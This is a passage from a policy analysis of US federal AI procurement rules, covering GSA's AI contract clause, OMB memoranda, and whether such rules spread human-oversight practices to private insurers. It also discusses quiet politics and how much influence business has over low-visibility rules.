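But an agency that buys a commercial product tends to accept commercial terms. Federal rules generally limit the clauses in such a purchase to those that the law requires or that fit customary commercial practice. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, points out that GSA's main contracts typically include vendors' standard license agreements. GSA's AI clause is an exception because it overrides conflicting vendor terms, but GSA had to revise it twice before vendors would tolerate most of it.

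Suppose an agency wants its software to hide each disability score until a rater has recorded a view, and no insurer has ever asked for that. If the change is minor, the software can still count as commercial. After a major redesign it might not, and the agency would then have to justify buying it instead of the standard version. The preference for commercial products therefore makes federal requests more likely to reach private customers, but it also discourages agencies from requesting anything those customers don't already want. Private markets can easily influence agencies instead, leaving them with whatever level of human control private buyers have accepted.

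### What travels with a product and what stays behind

The purchasing rules most likely to spread to private markets are those that protect the buyer from the vendor. An insurer wants notice before its vendor switches models, because the new model could make different mistakes that cost the insurer money. Zava copied GSA's clause for similar reasons, including the engineering time that a sudden change of model takes up. Appeals and careful human review protect claimants from the insurer, so the insurer has much less reason to pay for them.

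| Feature or duty | Who provides it | Could purchasing rules spread it? |
|---|---|---|
| Log or summary of an agent's steps | Vendor | Fairly likely, because it helps any buyer trace errors |
| Time to test a new model before the old one goes | Vendor | Fairly likely, if buyers ask at renewal |
| Stop control | Vendor, but the buyer needs another way to do the work | Likely as a feature, less likely as something a buyer could really use |
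| Planted errors and hidden scores | Vendor builds them, buyer runs them | Unlikely unless private buyers fear lawsuits or costly mistakes |
| Enough trained reviewers with enough time | Buyer | Very unlikely |
| Appeal to a person | Buyer | Unlikely; other laws matter more |
| Rules on what AI may decide alone | Buyer | Very unlikely through the product itself |

Even the features in the first rows help only if the buyer uses them. Zava writes that the right to try a new model is of little use to a buyer without its own test cases. Similarly, an insurer could receive complete logs of what its AI agent did and never read them.

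Default settings might bring a small part of what the rules require of users into private markets. A vendor could ship claims software that won't issue a refusal until a person has opened the file, and some insurers would leave that setting on. But a person can open a file in a second without reviewing it. In the earlier example with 1,200 claims a day, careful review of every claim needed 100 reviewers, which a software update can't supply.

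A vendor could also use its own terms to forbid customers from refusing claims without human review. To enforce this, it would have to find violations and give up the revenue from those customers. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, several times the public-sector revenue the company had expected for the whole year. The estimate covers all kinds of violations, many of which may have had nothing to do with human review, but it shows how much enforcement could cost a vendor.

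Only rules that apply to users of AI can impose duties on them. Federal benefits law, for example, already requires an insurer that runs an employer's disability plan to offer an appeal, whatever its software can do. If legislators want the insurer to limit what AI may decide alone, they will probably have to require that directly.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could compare vendors' commercial products and standard terms before and after October 19, 2026. They would record whether private customers can get step summaries, run their own tests, try a new model before the old one is retired, and get a written record of deletion. The baseline should come from 2025, before any draft of the clause was released, because some vendors may have started preparing once they saw a draft.

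A simple before-and-after comparison would give the clause credit for changes that were happening anyway. The study therefore needs similar vendors with no federal business:

Estimated spillover = (change among federal vendors) − (change among other vendors)

In an invented example, the share of federal vendors offering step summaries to private customers rises from 30 to 55 percent, while the share among other vendors rises from 25 to 40 percent. The estimated effect is 25 − 15, or 10 percentage points. If the other vendors added summaries partly to keep up with federal vendors, the true effect would be larger.

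Nearly all of the biggest labs sell to the government, so they have no good comparison group. Researchers could partly address this by comparing vendors that got the clause at different times, since it entered new contracts, GSA's main schedule and older contracts on different dates. If the clause is causing vendors to change, those that got it early should change first. Researchers should take the final measurements before December 2027, when the EU's rules on high-risk AI start to apply and give vendors another reason to add the same features, though some will prepare sooner.

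Researchers could check private contracts for GSA's wording and its unusual time limits by searching the agreements that public companies file with securities regulators. Those filings overrepresent large deals, so it would help to survey ordinary buyers too and ask where their terms came from. To learn whether human control improved as well as the products, researchers would also have to visit some insurers, count how many files each reviewer gets, and test how many wrong scores the reviewers catch.

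## Does low visibility make purchasing rules stronger or weaker?

Low visibility helped officials write AI purchasing rules quickly, but it probably isn't why those rules lasted. The minimum practices survived the change of president in 2025 mainly because Congress had ordered OMB to issue guidance. Because few people were watching, the practices were also easier to weaken, and vendors got a head start in responding to GSA's AI clause in 2026.

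### The case for working quietly

Legislatures have many other subjects to cover and often act on a technology only after a scandal. OMB took five months to turn its 2023 draft into a binding memorandum, and it gave agencies until December 2024 to comply. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the act's oversight duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027. Although most US agencies needed extensions, their final deadline still came 20 months before the European one.

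Specialists also strongly influenced the text. Friedler and Selbst trace much of the Biden memorandum to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a White House paper from October 2022 that had no legal force and drew on about a decade of research and advocacy. Some sentences on testing are the same in both documents. In about 18 months, recommendations from researchers and civil rights groups became binding on federal agencies without legislators having to vote on the details.

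Supporters can add that a new president gains little by abolishing a rule most voters have never heard of.

But the early history suggests that even rules that get little public attention need outside pressure. OMB had not written the guidance that Congress wanted when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Public attention to AI then rose sharply, the White House took a series of actions on AI, and OMB published its draft a year after ChatGPT's release. While few people were watching, OMB could ignore an instruction from Congress with almost no political consequences.

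### What survived in 2025

The Trump administration cut the memorandum from about 14,700 words to 9,700 and removed the words "equity" and "bias" entirely. The parts connected to a highly public political fight disappeared, but most of the minimum practices, which nobody had campaigned on, remained. This gives some support to the argument that low visibility makes purchasing rules stronger.

However, Friedler and Selbst's explanations have little to do with low visibility. The two statutes still required a memorandum, based partly on Trump's own principles, and agencies needed one in practice. Some of the same people were also involved, including Lynne Parker, who worked on AI policy in the White House under Trump, Biden and Trump again. Friedler and Selbst also suggest that officials didn't want to repeat drafting a memorandum and taking public comments. If so, the openness of the original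 process helped protect the rules it produced.

The requirement that software vendors attest to secure development was at least as obscure. Congress had not ordered OMB to create it, and OMB rescinded it in January 2026. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that an order from Congress protects a rule better than obscurity does.

Officials can also remove protections quietly. Ten weeks after Trump ordered the revision, OMB issued a new memorandum that dropped the notice requirement and the general opt-out. For some other cuts, Friedler and Selbst can't tell whether OMB wanted to change the policy or just shorten the text. If two specialists comparing the documents line by line can't tell, a person claiming disability benefits is unlikely to notice that anything changed.

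### Why business tends to win when voters aren't watching

*Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the last chapter of political scientist Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), gives the main reason to distrust rules made with little public attention. Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue. When voters ignore a subject, politicians have little reason to learn about it, so they tend to defer to the managers who know it best and can afford to lobby. Culpepper argues that this deference and lobbying capacity matter more than campaign donations.

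Businesses can get what they want even when a policy effort seems to fail. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, describes a Dutch committee on takeovers that looked like a failure. Managers dominated the committee, and it left companies' defenses against hostile takeovers in place, which was what the managers wanted most.

*When and why does business lose*, a study of European lawmaking, puts some limits on the theory. It covers the positions of more than a thousand companies, associations and other groups on 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Business was less successful than citizen groups overall, but it could protect its interests when there was little conflict between interest groups or when the European Parliament had a restricted role. US purchasing rules resemble the cases where Parliament's role was restricted, because Congress doesn't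 vote on the rules' text, although European laws and American contract clauses are quite different.

### Who took part in writing the rules

Officials asked for comments on all three of the main drafts, but they publicized them very differently:

| Draft | How people could learn of it | Time to comment | Comments | Known participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum, November 2023 | Announcement by Vice President Harris and a Federal Register notice | Nearly five weeks | 208 | Trade groups, civil rights and privacy groups, academics, former officials |
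| GSA clause, March 2026 | A contract-update web page and an automated email to its subscribers | Two weeks, extended to four | No published count | Mainly vendors and their advisers |
| GSA clause, June 2026 | A Federal Register notice and a listening session | Until August | More than 75 | Vendors, trade groups, four civil liberties groups, a procurement scholar |

In 2023, commenters disagreed about OMB's AI guidance. The Information Technology Industry Council complained that OMB was "defining virtually all applications as high-risk", according to Government Executive's *Experts warn that OMB’s AI guidance could slow federal adoption* (2023). Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, objected to letting everyone opt out of AI. The Postal Service uses AI to read handwritten ZIP codes, and Ho pointed out that an opt-out would mean hiring thousands of people to read them. The Center for Democracy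 & Technology (CDT) worried instead that agencies would fail to recognize risky uses. CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum* (2024) later drew on comments from several advocacy and research groups.

Neither side dominated. OMB replied to the comments in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024). It gave agencies four more months to comply and listed cases where an opt-out might not be appropriate. It also accepted summaries of training data, after commenters warned that exhaustive records could expose vendors' trade secrets. Critics of the waiver power won a requirement that agencies publish a summary of each waiver, and OMB added the biometric identification of suspects to its list of uses presumed to be serious. OMB refused to ban any use outright, including predictive policing and emotion recognition.

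Written comments were only one way to reach officials. Transparency advocates complained in EPIC's *Civil Society Letter re White House OMB RFC* (2023) that the White House and other executive offices had "met numerous times with corporate leaders".

GSA's March 2026 draft AI clause is the best example of a low-visibility rule. GSA posted it on a page about an update to its main set of vendor contracts and allowed two weeks for comments. GSA doesn't seem to have announced it publicly beyond an automated email, according to FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*. Jennifer Aubel, a consultant with nearly 20 years of experience in GSA contracts, had never seen such a large change introduced this way. On March 19, the day before comments were due, GSA extended the deadline to April 3 at industry's request, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement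 Terms and Conditions*. Some firms may have known about the clause before March, since Holland & Knight says a first version appeared on another GSA platform in January.

Culpepper's theory doesn't explain the content of the March draft, which was so hard on vendors that Jessica Tillipman called it "governance by sledgehammer". GSA wrote a rule that business hated while hardly anyone was watching. The theory fits the next stage better. Most people who subscribe to a contract-update page sell through the contracts, so vendors heard first, got more time and pushed for changes. By the end of September, GSA had narrowed the clause and softened many of its duties.

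The June draft attracted roughly a third as many comments as OMB's. This may be partly because it was less visible, and partly because a contract clause is narrower and more technical than a policy for every agency. The civil liberties groups got their clearest win on the "unbiased AI principles", which many vendors also wanted removed.

Many of the objections were sensible, so a vendor's success doesn't prove that it had too much power. Who can take part every time is more revealing. Ross Nodurft, who heads the Alliance for Digital Innovation, criticized OMB's draft at a House hearing in December 2023 and responded to GSA's final clause in October 2026. A week later, in FedScoop's *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology* (2026), he urged companies to help with the overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Businesses weren't the only repeat participants,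 since CDT and the Electronic Privacy Information Center also took part in both 2023 and 2026. But reports on the GSA drafts name no union or group of benefit claimants among the respondents. In 2023, by contrast, some commenters asked OMB to make agencies consult federal workers, and OMB added language about it.

### An obscure rule is easy to ignore

Low visibility can help agencies avoid a rule as well as help vendors shape it. Friedler and Selbst compare how two departments described the risks of their AI in the 2024 inventory. Veterans Affairs wrote at length about its model for predicting suicide, warning that clinicians might rely too much on the score and disclosing that the model's performance was getting worse. The Justice Department wrote "None" as the key risk of every system it had to assess, including ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector with well-known accuracy problems.

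Both departments were following the same memorandum. Friedler and Selbst conclude that the memorandum's effect depends on whether each administration enforces its own rules, and on pressure from civil society and public attention. Low visibility can therefore help a rule last for years, but it can also leave the rule with little effect.

### Should officials set norms for the whole economy?

If a purchasing rule changed how private insurers use AI, officials and vendors would have set a norm for millions of policyholders who never knew the rule existed. Critics can object that such norms belong to legislatures, which debate in public and answer to everyone affected. Yukins made a similar point about accessible software. Palantir also argued that GSA had no independent authority to make a governmentwide rule, as Will reported. Palantir had commercial reasons to object, but whether GSA had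 that authority doesn't depend on them.

The usual reply is that a government may choose how it runs its own offices. OMB took this position in 2024, telling commenters that its memorandum regulated agencies' own use of AI, not the public. It also declined to extend the memorandum's practices to state and local governments that run federally funded programs. A benefits agency can tell its raters to read a file before refusing a claim without a new law, but that instruction doesn't bind private insurers.

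This is a good defense of the minimum practices. Friedler and Selbst add that the memoranda have more democratic legitimacy than a company's own AI policy, because the public could comment on them and administrations of both parties kept most of the content. The defense is weaker for people who value purchasing rules mainly as a way to change private markets, because they can't present a rule as the government managing its own operations while counting on it to govern insurers.

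They can answer that insurers would be copying the rule voluntarily. Where that is true, the objection is much weaker, since companies often copy good ideas from their competitors. The objection is stronger when officials use the government's buying power to control a firm's other business, as Hegseth did when he ordered military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic.

The reason for choosing a quiet method matters too. Using a contract clause is easy to defend if the reason is that Congress is busy, but much harder if the reason is that voters would reject the rule if they knew about it. Opponents can also use the same method. GSA's March draft would have used contract terms to override vendors' own limits on AI.

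### How long the rules last

OMB can replace a memorandum with another in a few weeks. Will reported that GSA's clause stands until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule. A formal rule would be harder to undo, because repealing it would normally require another round of public comment. OMB's memorandum on political bias in language models will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

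Congress also required OMB to update its AI guidance periodically, which makes sense for a technology that changes so fast. In 2024, OMB moved its lists of presumed serious uses to an appendix to make them easier to revise. A year later, the next administration cut the lists by almost half.

A statute could give people rights that a new president can't remove, such as notice that an agency used AI in refusing their claim. Congress could also let them sue, as it did for accessible technology in 1998. In 2024, Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis proposed the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have required agencies to test and monitor risky AI and to put safeguards in their contracts. A Senate committee approved the bill, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

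Putting every detail into law would have drawbacks. If Congress adopted the "principal basis" test, for example, agencies might be stuck with its loopholes for decades. Vendors would lobby Congress as well. Maryland's law requires the state to have a governance document for its own use of AI, according to Friedler and Selbst. The two federal statutes work in much the same way, which is why OMB could weaken the practices without violating either one. Congress could deal with this by putting a few basic rights into law and leaving testing methods and lists of uses to OMB.

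### When AI is front-page news

By autumn 2026, AI risk was front-page news, and the White House was publicly negotiating with the largest AI companies. On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Six companies later agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

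GSA updated the memo containing its final AI clause one day before Trump signed the accord. People can worry a lot about AI and still never hear of a contract clause. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a set of articles on Culpepper's theory, argues that people create salience, so it isn't a fixed property of a policy area. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, his 2021 comment on those articles, Culpepper wrote that quiet lobbying "seems alive and well" even though politics has become noisier.

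One part of GSA's clause attracted wider attention. FedScoop pointed out that the March draft's "any lawful Government purpose" license echoed the terms at issue in the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic. GSA dropped the broad license in June. The publicity may have contributed to that decision, although vendors had their own reasons to oppose the license.

The accord is difficult to reconcile with the view that public attention reduces business power. Even with AI on the front pages, the companies negotiated their own promises and face no legal penalty for breaking them. Congress could still respond with something stronger. The accord addresses how companies manage the AI they build for all their customers, which a purchasing clause can't easily do without running into the limits of the Procurement Act. But internal safety teams and outside auditors at six AI companies don't determine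 whether a federal rater has to read a disability file before the software refuses the claim.
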